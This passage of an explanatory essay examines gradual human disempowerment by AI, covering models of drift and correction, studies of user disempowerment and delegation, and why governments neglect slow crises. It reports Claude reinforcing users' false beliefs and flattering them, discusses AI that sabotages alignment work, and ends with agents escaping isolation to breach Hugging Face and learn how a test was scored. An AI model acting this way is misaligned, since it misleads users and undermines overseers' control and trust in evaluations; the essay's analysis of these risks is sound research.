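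### Whether a partial loss could last

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a partial loss of control would be unstable. People who had fairly well-aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo damage such as manipulation by social media. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Shulman could imagine one kind of mixed world that might last, in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China, for example, while Japan survived with its AI assistants and robot army still under human control.

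Christiano also thought the period in between might be short, but he focused on it because it contained the last moments when people could still act. He described a way it might last longer, at least as people experienced it. If alignment failed, he thought people would most likely still prevent the most obvious disasters, such as AI systems tampering with cameras or killing people, and would have other AI systems to help defend them. These protections would eventually fail, but quite late.

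Their disagreement is mainly about whether roughly aligned AI systems can repair their own faults. One commenter objected to the optimistic answer because a system with slightly wrong aims might pursue those aims when people asked it to solve alignment. People would be safe if they could check its solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along.

Davidson extends Shulman's side of the argument in a 2025 post. He argues that millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while a slow scenario unfolded. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they were too misaligned to make much progress, they would either be sabotaging the work, which would make this a case of AI seeking power, or not care about it, which people would probably notice. He allows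 that a middling level of alignment might persist anyway, or that companies might solve the problem and choose not to use the solution.

Even if Shulman is right, a good ending is no more likely, because an unstable situation can also tip towards nearly total loss.

### A model of drift and correction

A simple model can separate these disagreements. Let *h* be people's influence over important decisions, from 0 for none to 1 for full influence. Each year it changes at the rate

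−*d* + *c* × *h* × (1 − *h*)

*d* is the drift, the influence people lose each year because delegating is useful to them. The rest is correction, which is weak when *h* is near 1, because there is little loss to notice, and when *h* is near 0, because people no longer have the means to act. *c* is how strongly people respond, which includes how much they want their influence back. The values below are illustrative.

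With *c* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.064, correction equals drift at two levels of influence, 0.8 and 0.2. The higher level is stable. If influence slips to 0.7, correction rises to 0.084 a year, which is more than the drift, so influence returns to 0.8. Below 0.2, correction is weaker than drift and influence keeps falling. At 0.15, for example, correction is only 0.051 a year. Correction is strongest when *h* is 0.5, where it reaches 0.1 a year, so if drift is above 0.1, influence falls to zero from any starting point.

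| Situation | Drift (*d*) | Response (*c*) | Stable level | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to remove most of the drift | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Moderate drift | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fierce competition | 0.12 | 0.4 | None | Already past it |
| Fierce competition, with good AI advisers | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Moderate drift, but people lose interest | 0.064 | 0.25 | None | Already past it |

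Jedlička in effect objects that *c* is set to zero in the gradual scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues could accept a positive *c* and still expect disaster, as long as the drift *d* is more than a quarter of *c*. Competition raises *d*. Good advisers and organised resistance raise *c*, while comfort, attachment to AI and beliefs that justify surrender lower it. Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another healthy, given that they start out healthy. In the model they do if drift is low enough, but otherwise the healthy start only delays the disaster.

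A temporary slowdown in the decline could mislead people. With drift at 0.12 and *c* at 0.4, their influence takes about 21 years to fall from 0.8 to 0.2. It falls by 0.056 a year at first, slows to 0.02 a year when it reaches 0.5, where correction is strongest, and then speeds up again. Somebody looking at the figures in year ten could reasonably conclude that resistance was working. A treaty that cut drift to 0.064 that year would let influence recover to 0.8, but the same treaty in year 22 would be too late to reverse the decline.

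A stronger treaty might still work, because the point of no return depends on the drift. At an influence of 0.1, people would recover if drift fell below 0.036. "Irreversible" therefore means that no realistic policy could reduce the drift enough, which depends on politics as well as on how much influence people have lost. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish having little influence at a given moment from being likely to lose it for good. A society with an influence of 0.15 could recover if its drift were 0.04 but would lose its influence for good if its drift were 0.064, so measuring influence alone would not show which outcome to expect.

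The model treats humanity as a single group with fixed habits, which is close to what Jedlička objects to. In reality, a revolution might lift influence from 0.15 to 0.35 within a month, and one country might recover while its neighbour did not. The model also allows influence to settle at a comfortable 0.8, whereas Shulman would expect people with that much influence to use AI to push the drift towards zero. Nobody has estimated *c* or *d* for a real society. That would require records of both the decisions people handed over to AI systems and the ones they tried to take back.

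## What has been measured so far

Most of the available figures measure how much people use AI, and few measure whether people could still stop an AI system or change what it does. In the slow scenarios, people lose that ability.

### Use, dependence and loss of influence

Suppose a tax office lets an AI system draft its assessments. At first the office merely uses the system, because its inspectors could still do the work. Once they retire, the office depends on it. If the minister orders gentler treatment of small businesses and the assessments stay the same, the office has lost influence.

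Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence need not lead to a loss of influence. A city depends completely on its waterworks, yet its voters can replace the people who run it. Conversely, someone who has never used AI could lose influence if the government no longer needed taxpayers.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. On this definition, the most direct evidence of falling influence would be failed attempts to reset something. A researcher could track how often public bodies succeed when they try to overrule or withdraw an AI system. If 90 out of 100 attempts succeeded this year, and only 40 out of 100 similar attempts succeeded five years later, people would probably have lost influence. A fall in the number of attempts would be harder to interpret, because people stop trying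 both when they are satisfied and when they have given up.

Any such measure also involves value judgements. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but note that a score depends on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A country could score 0.5 if everyone has a moderate say, or if half the people have a full say and the rest have none.

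### What Kulveit and colleagues would track

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three areas in their argument. Each area has its own difficulties.

| Area | Proposed indicators | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make; unsupervised spending by AI systems; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | A board may formally approve decisions that an AI system really made |
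| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture passes from one person to another; AI systems' ability to move people, persuade them or invent ideologies | People and AI systems often write things together |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Laws were hard to understand long before AI |

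They would also watch for effects that pass from one area to another, for example through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation.

Most of these indicators measure use. The last, on whether democratic mechanisms still work, comes closest to measuring influence and is probably the hardest to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no outside reference point for judging how well many institutions serve people. They also leave open where the critical thresholds lie, and how to tell AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence.

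### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Some of the most direct evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

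Sharma and colleagues define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them into putting economic needs above the environment, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

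A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for a conversation to disempower the user in one of these ways. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of doctors, who have such potential even if they never misuse it, because they control their patients' access to medicine and much of what the patients know about their own health. Sharma and colleagues counted disempowerment as actualised only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted taking the AI system's advice.

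To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
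| Actualised distortion of beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Actualised distortion of value judgements | None detected |
| Severely vulnerable users, such as people in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies a lot by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

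In the severe cases, Claude more often agreed with what users already believed than invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. It told some users that strangers really were spying on them and others that they really were prophets. Some users asked dozens of times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner, and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. In the actualised cases, a few of these users regretted sending them, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to believe them.

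### The rise over time and the higher ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

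The researchers could not identify the cause of the increase. It roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened over several months, which a release alone cannot explain. Users also asked about more personal subjects over time, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

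A hypothetical example shows how the last of these could mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 400 are complaints about simple mistakes and 30 (3%) have the potential to disempower someone. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and the complaints fall to 100, the same 30 conversations become 4.3% of the remaining 700.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true for each of the three kinds of distortion, and also when users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and these signs often included expressions of regret.

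A company that trains its models to win approval might train them to flatter users and take over their decisions, which resembles Christiano's problem with proxy measures. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a system that scores a model's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. At least on these artificial prompts, the standard training signal did not seem to cause the problem, but it did not reliably correct it either.

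### What single transcripts leave out

Sharma and colleagues could see individual conversations but not what happened outside them. Someone might follow Claude's advice, regret it a month later and never mention it to Claude, so the actualised rates are probably too low. If someone consulted Claude about every decision for a year, each request might look harmless on its own. The results also come from one company's product, whose users may differ from other people.

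The ratings are imperfect too. The second model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

A larger gap separates this study from the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues. Situational disempowerment concerns whether people see their situation clearly and act on their values, whatever options they have. A citizen with accurate beliefs and authentic values could still live under a government that ignores everyone. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest the two may be linked because people working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, even if the assisted work expresses their values less well. The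 study did not test this.

### Delegation inside an AI company

Some of the most detailed figures on delegated work come from Anthropic itself. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that the figure was 90% by October, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

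Leading research is a better measure of influence than writing code, because the person who decides what to build may never type a line. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The company said that none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude has also become better at choosing the next step in research. In an internal test on difficult points in real research sessions, its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, The Next Web reported.

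METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI was much of the reason. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so other researchers cannot easily check the conclusion.

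During METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The acceleration METR found doesn't show that even the head of an AI company cannot slow the pace, because METR compared the pace with a year earlier, and much of the acceleration must have come before Amodei's appeal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a better clue to competitive pressure. In it, the company says it would expect its figures to shift if AI developers coordinated their pace. This resembles the game with two firms and their human reviewers, in which neither firm gains by holding back alone.

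### Delegation elsewhere

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a typical session, the person still made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction.

People can set the goal themselves and still delegate something important to an AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations, in more than half of which people handed consequential tasks to Claude.

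How much people delegate to AI seems to depend partly on the product. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when the same family of models did the work. This suggests a company can increase delegation by redesigning a product, without making the AI system more capable.

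The same report contains evidence against the idea that AI simply displaces workers. In work typical of higher-paid occupations, Claude produced more, but its users also took part more, with about one and a half times as many turns as in the lowest-paid group. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, or they may be in the comfortable early stage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The survey covered regular Claude users, around 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs, so it provides little evidence about people whose employers have replaced them.

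*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises a study of more than 20 employers in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Armstrong and Shah's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. Where companies used generative AI, workers moved from doing a task to supervising it. For example, some customer service staff now oversee a bot's conversations with customers.

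Armstrong and Shah trace this change back to the first autopilots of the 1950s, and note that machinists went through it when computers began to control their mills. Supervising machines can be skilled, well-paid work, as in a nuclear power station, or tedious checking of one output after another. Employers seem largely to decide which kind of work their staff get. The companies used AI in very different ways, which suggests that competition was not yet forcing them all down the same path, and the most mature projects often needed the support of experts close to the work. But most of the interviews took place before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so competition may not have had time to narrow the options.

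### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the indicator with the longest record, and it has long been stable in the United States. A lasting fall would fit the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but ordinary automation, higher monopoly profits or weaker unions could also cause one.

A stable labour share would not be very reassuring either. In the earlier ten-task example, workers still receive everything the economy produces when machines can do seven of the tasks, but only a fifth of it when machines can do nine. An official who watched only labour's share would have seen no change until just before it collapsed. The real economy is much messier, but labour's share could also stay stable there until automation was far advanced. AI's share of GDP, the other figure that Kulveit and colleagues want measured, might give an earlier warning, although economists would first have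 to agree on how to separate AI from other capital.

### Skills

The best-known medical evidence of skill loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. Doctors who had become used to AI assistance found precancerous growths less often when working without it than doctors had before the hospitals introduced AI. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. The result also does not show that the loss is permanent. Researchers would have to take the AI away and see how quickly the doctors recovered.

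Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required at the companies in the MIT study. Some tools allowed people to manage with less expertise, while others required as much as before or more. Anthropic got similarly mixed results in January 2026 when it projected what jobs would look like without the tasks Claude already performs. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket sales and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Anthropic calculated this from lists of tasks and did not measure anyone's ability.

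Many lost skills would not affect people's influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite positioning. The skills that matter most for a slow catastrophe are the ones people need to judge an AI system's work or to manage without the system. If a hospital's doctors detect less by eye, the hospital is in a better position if they can still tell when the AI system is failing.

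### Music, articles and companions

AI could produce most of a society's culture and still have little influence on it if nobody paid attention to what it made. On the music streaming service Deezer, AI-generated tracks make up a large share of new uploads but so far only a small share of what people listen to. Kulveit and colleagues propose counting widely consumed content, which would avoid the overestimate of AI's influence that comes from counting uploads.

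The small audience for AI-generated tracks may be temporary, since platforms decide what to recommend and a service that earned more from these tracks could promote them. But it is evidence that volume alone is not enough to displace human work while people are still the paying customers.

Written work may be changing in a way that audience figures would not capture. According to Anthropic, the median chat or office conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. That prompt might include detailed notes and a firm argument, or it might be one line. If it is one line, Claude would make most of the choices in the article, though readers would probably credit them to a person.

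The evidence on relationships with AI is thinner. In conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, Sharma and colleagues found that users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Such conversations were a small part of the total, and a general-purpose assistant is a poor place to look for them because people who want an AI companion can use a dedicated app.

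### How often officials overrule the machine

If officials almost never overrule automated advice, human review may be a formality. In Poland, for example, a computer system sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the category but very rarely did. They may have trusted the system too much, had no time to question it, or agreed with it.

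The rate at which officials overrule an AI system does not measure how well they catch its errors. Suppose a system makes recommendations on 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. Clerks overrule 100 of the wrong ones and no others, which is 1% of all recommendations and a fifth of the errors. After an upgrade, the system gets only 50 wrong out of another 10,000, and the clerks overrule 40 of those. The overrule rate has fallen to 0.4%, which looks like weaker oversight, but the clerks now catch four-fifths of the errors.

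Anthropic's figures are open to the same doubt. KSL reported that the company said it screened every action by its AI agents on its main internal platform before the agents carried it out. In August 2026, it said, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything improper, or that the screening missed a lot.

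An agency could learn more by inserting known errors and counting how many its staff catch. It would have to repeat the test, because attention can fade. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests for approval may make people less attentive, and that long use of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Even a perfect score would show only that staff can correct individual cases, not that the public can still change the rules the system applies, which matters more for the slow scenarios.

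### What experts expect

Since nobody has observed a slow catastrophe, estimates of its probability depend on judgement. In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario, fast or slow, stood out as the most likely. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and the ability to delegate long tasks to AI systems.

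Later estimates by individuals vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability, but they quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, who described the production web. Critch put a 50% chance on humanity gradually giving up control after human-level AI is developed, in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

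Tom Davidson's guess implies a much lower figure. He guesses that disempowerment despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI, so someone who put the risk from misaligned AI at 20% would put the risk of disempowerment at 2%. Critch's estimate does not assume that alignment has been solved, and Davidson's does not require extinction, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap. Critch and Davidson also disagree about whether people, with AI to help them, could agree to stop.

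### Gradual disempowerment or ordinary automation

A finding supports the slow scenarios only to the extent that it would be less likely without them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that gradual disempowerment is under way, and a 95% chance that workers would become supervisors if it is, compared with 90% if it is not. Learning that workers have become supervisors should then raise that person's estimate of gradual disempowerment to only about 10.5%.

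Most of the evidence on work, such as more AI-written code, more delegation and some loss of old skills, is what any useful new tool would produce. Claude's rise from leading 1% of research at Anthropic to leading 26% within months is harder to match in the history of automation, and it makes a fast version of the scenarios more plausible. But it is evidence about how fast people delegate, and they could in principle delegate very quickly and still keep control.

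The higher ratings for disempowering conversations fit the slow scenarios somewhat better than ordinary automation, because those scenarios depend on people liking what weakens them. But the ratings could also reflect people's enjoyment of flattery, and many products that people later regret using have never threatened anyone's control of society. The wide variation among the MIT companies and the finding that people still make most of the planning decisions fit ordinary automation better. These findings are only weak evidence against the slow scenarios, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence only as AI becomes able to replace them.

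Evidence of failed reversals would distinguish the two much more clearly. There might be a 50% chance under gradual disempowerment, and a 5% chance otherwise, that companies or ministries would try to take work back from AI systems and still be unable to after a few years. Seeing such failures would raise the same person's estimate from 10% to about 53%.

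## Why governments respond to events more than to trends

Even strong evidence of gradual disempowerment would change little unless someone in government treated it as a problem. Governments know of far more problems than they have time for, and political scientists have long studied how they choose which ones to address.

### How an issue reaches the agenda

The best-known account is the political scientist John Kingdon's, from 1984. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, describes the three "streams" that Kingdon thought ran separately through a political system:

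- **Problems** are conditions that officials have come to see as theirs to solve.
- **Policies** are proposals that specialists work out, often long before anyone asks for them.
- **Politics** covers elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood.

An issue gets its chance when all three come together in a brief "policy window". For example, an engineer might spend ten years recommending barriers at a level crossing without success. Then a train hits a school bus there a month before an election, and the barriers go up within weeks. Kingdon called people like the engineer policy entrepreneurs, because they keep a proposal ready and push it when a window opens. Later researchers added that reaching the agenda doesn't guarantee adoption, since politicians still have to bargain over whether to adopt anything.

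Officials learn about problems from statistics, reviews of existing programmes and dramatic events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon thought statistics and reviews often failed to get attention without "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. A trend appears mainly in statistics, so it is less likely than a dramatic event to get officials' attention.

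### Focusing events

Kingdon called such a crisis a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, made the idea precise enough to test on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm affects a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will have much effect.

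Events vary in how much they change policy, and many change little. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and an already polarised debate. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, note that school shootings in the United States capture attention but seldom lead to new policy. They also cite evidence that a single event rarely opens a policy window, and that it tends to take repeated experience of the same problem.

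### What a slow AI catastrophe lacks

In a slow AI catastrophe, even a historian could not identify the day on which people lost control. Newspapers would therefore have no event to report, and ministers would have no particular reason to act this month instead of next year.

A slow-onset AI catastrophe may also have no identifiable victims, because relative disempowerment affects everyone. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are easy to identify, but a government can give them benefits without addressing the loss of control. Research on the US Congress suggests that this response is more likely. A 2024 study by Schiff, cited by Signé, found that social media discussion of AI's economic side influenced what Congress paid attention to, but discussion of its ethics did not.

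There is also no culprit. Any chief executive in Critch's production web could truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that their company had bought the same software as everyone else.

Slow-onset AI risks also lack a ready policy proposal. Congress had been debating oil-spill bills for years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. A minister who accepted every premise of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still have to decide what a law should require, because an inspector cannot check a rule such as "keep people in charge". Meanwhile, delegating more to AI has capable advocates. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they promote certain problems, offer their own products as solutions and lobby for those solutions.

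A danger can reach the agenda without most of these features, as COVID-19 did. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it was not sudden by Birkland's standard, since about two months passed between the first reports in China and known community spread in the United States. It was also global, and officials knew of it before the public did. Yet it dominated the business of Congress, far more than SARS, Ebola or two outbreaks of influenza had. Case numbers can rise so fast that they affect the agenda much as a sudden shock would.

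So a slow AI catastrophe may still reach the agenda if some indicator of it moves fast enough, but getting the right response is harder. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020. All of them dealt with the effects of the pandemic, and none changed institutions to prevent another one, although the study covered only the first nine months and would have missed later reforms.

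### Creeping crises

Crisis researchers call dangers of this kind "creeping crises." In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a creeping crisis by five features, and a slow AI catastrophe would have most of them.

| Feature | In a slow AI catastrophe | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| It threatens widely shared values or life-sustaining systems | People lose the power to govern themselves and, in the worst case, access to food and energy | Yes, if the argument is right |
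| It develops over time and space | Delegation spreads over years between firms, ministries and countries | Yes |
| Precursor events foreshadow it | Possible examples are the 2010 flash crash, or an office that can no longer work without its software | Unclear |
| Political or public attention to it varies | News outlets discovered gradual disempowerment in 2026, while policy reports gave passive loss of control less space | Yes |
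| Authorities address it only partly | Regulators test AI systems for dangerous abilities, which reveals little about who makes the decisions | Yes, if there is a danger to address |

Precursor events are harder to recognize for AI than for antibiotic resistance. Doctors who find a resistant infection can identify the cause in a laboratory, so they know it belongs to a larger problem. An office that depends on its software might be an early sign of human disempowerment or an ordinary case of automation. The definition of a creeping crisis works well in hindsight but gives little help in distinguishing an emerging crisis from a false alarm.

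Boin and colleagues see an advantage in slow crises because they give authorities time to act. But authorities often waste that time, because attention can fade once they treat a symptom, even though the cause keeps growing. The Reagan administration began to define AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, when many other Americans had already died.

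The study of existential risk itself may have the same bias towards events. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that researchers have mostly looked for a single catastrophe that leads directly to human extinction. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes it worse, and exposure is how much of society it can reach. Suppose better testing halves the chance that a widely used AI system fails. Over the same years, vulnerability doubles because the staff who could work without the system leave, and exposure doubles because twice as many public services adopt it. The risk has then doubled, even though the testing team can report a success.

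Liu and colleagues warn that simple remedies can do harm. A government with little political will could fund technical AI safety research, regard the problem as solved and avoid more demanding changes. The formula gives zero risk when the hazard is zero, so it suits Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk better than gradual disempowerment, the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues in which people can lose control without any external shock.

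### What voters reward

Politicians may also neglect prevention because it wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether the president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief or on preparedness, such as flood defences. They used data from more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time to rule out lasting differences between places, and they adjusted for national swings in each election.

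An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. In line with these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

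Spending just before an election won about as many votes as spending over the previous three years, so the usual summary, that voters are short-sighted, doesn't quite fit. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Part of the problem with preparedness may therefore be that so little of the money goes to individuals. Healy and Malhotra could not test this properly, because the share was only 0.4%. They also had no measure of news coverage. Their $15 figure is an average, so the next dollar would probably prevent less damage.

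Election results do not show what voters want, either. When Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked Americans directly for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. State and local ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention but rarely hear about it. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

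If they are right, a government that prepared for a slow AI catastrophe could win votes by publicising its work. But people know what a flood is, and many have seen one, so support for flood defences is only weak evidence that voters would pay to keep human tax inspectors when an AI system could do the job, particularly if the system made fewer mistakes.

### Attention to crises as a cause

In most of these accounts, attention to sudden crises lets slow dangers grow. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* goes further and makes that attention the main cause of disempowerment. The argument has three steps:

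1. AI systems that select information for attention favour short, emotional crises. Institutions move money and staff to whatever is most visible, and come to see human deliberation as too slow, so they delegate more.
2. Each crisis takes analysts and funds away from long-term work. The experts leave, and eventually an institution can no longer question what its AI systems recommend.
3. The systems keep the values that people gave them at the start. People's values change, but by then nobody has the capacity to revise the systems.

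The claim that crises crowd out prevention is plausible, and familiar to many people who have worked in an overstretched office. The argument that crises also lead governments to delegate more work to AI is weaker, because a government in a hurry could hire more people instead. Delegation could also spread without crises because AI systems are cheaper, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

Sahoo estimates that human capacity would pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This figure comes from a simulation and not from observation. In the model, an institution's capacity to question its AI systems, *C*, changes each year according to

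*C* next year = *C* × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09)

where *D* is the share of decisions it has delegated, from 0 to 1, and the 0.09 applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. With everything delegated and the capacity unused, it shrinks by 17% a year. If the point of no return is a tenth of the original capacity, the institution reaches it in just over 12 years, and if it is a twentieth, in just over 16. So the date depends on where the modeller puts the threshold as well as on the two rates. With other rates, Sahoo gets anything from 8 to 50 years.

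Sahoo considers the result robust because all the tested rates lead to the threshold. But the formula has no term for training or recruitment, so capacity can never recover. As long as an institution keeps delegating, the rates determine only how soon it reaches the threshold. The evidence for the rates is also mixed. It comes from research on varied subjects, including outsourcing and prison privatisation, and one paper cited for the loss of unused skills, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, argues that short-term memories do not fade because of time alone.

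Sahoo also tests the crowding-out step on the American federal budget, where spending classed as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the percentages are presumably shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. Even if the spending is classified correctly, AI can explain little of the fall. The figures support the idea that emergencies displace prevention, though Sahoo concedes that this needs testing in other countries. They don't show whether AI systems then take over.

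### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The year 2026 offers a rough test of whether governments respond more to events than to trends. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

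The official response was quick:

- On 3 August, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026), the House of Representatives' cybersecurity committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing.
- On 9 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman, citing what Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes as "new, disturbing evidence". The company had until 1 October to answer 16 questions, as The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) shows that the concern crossed party lines.
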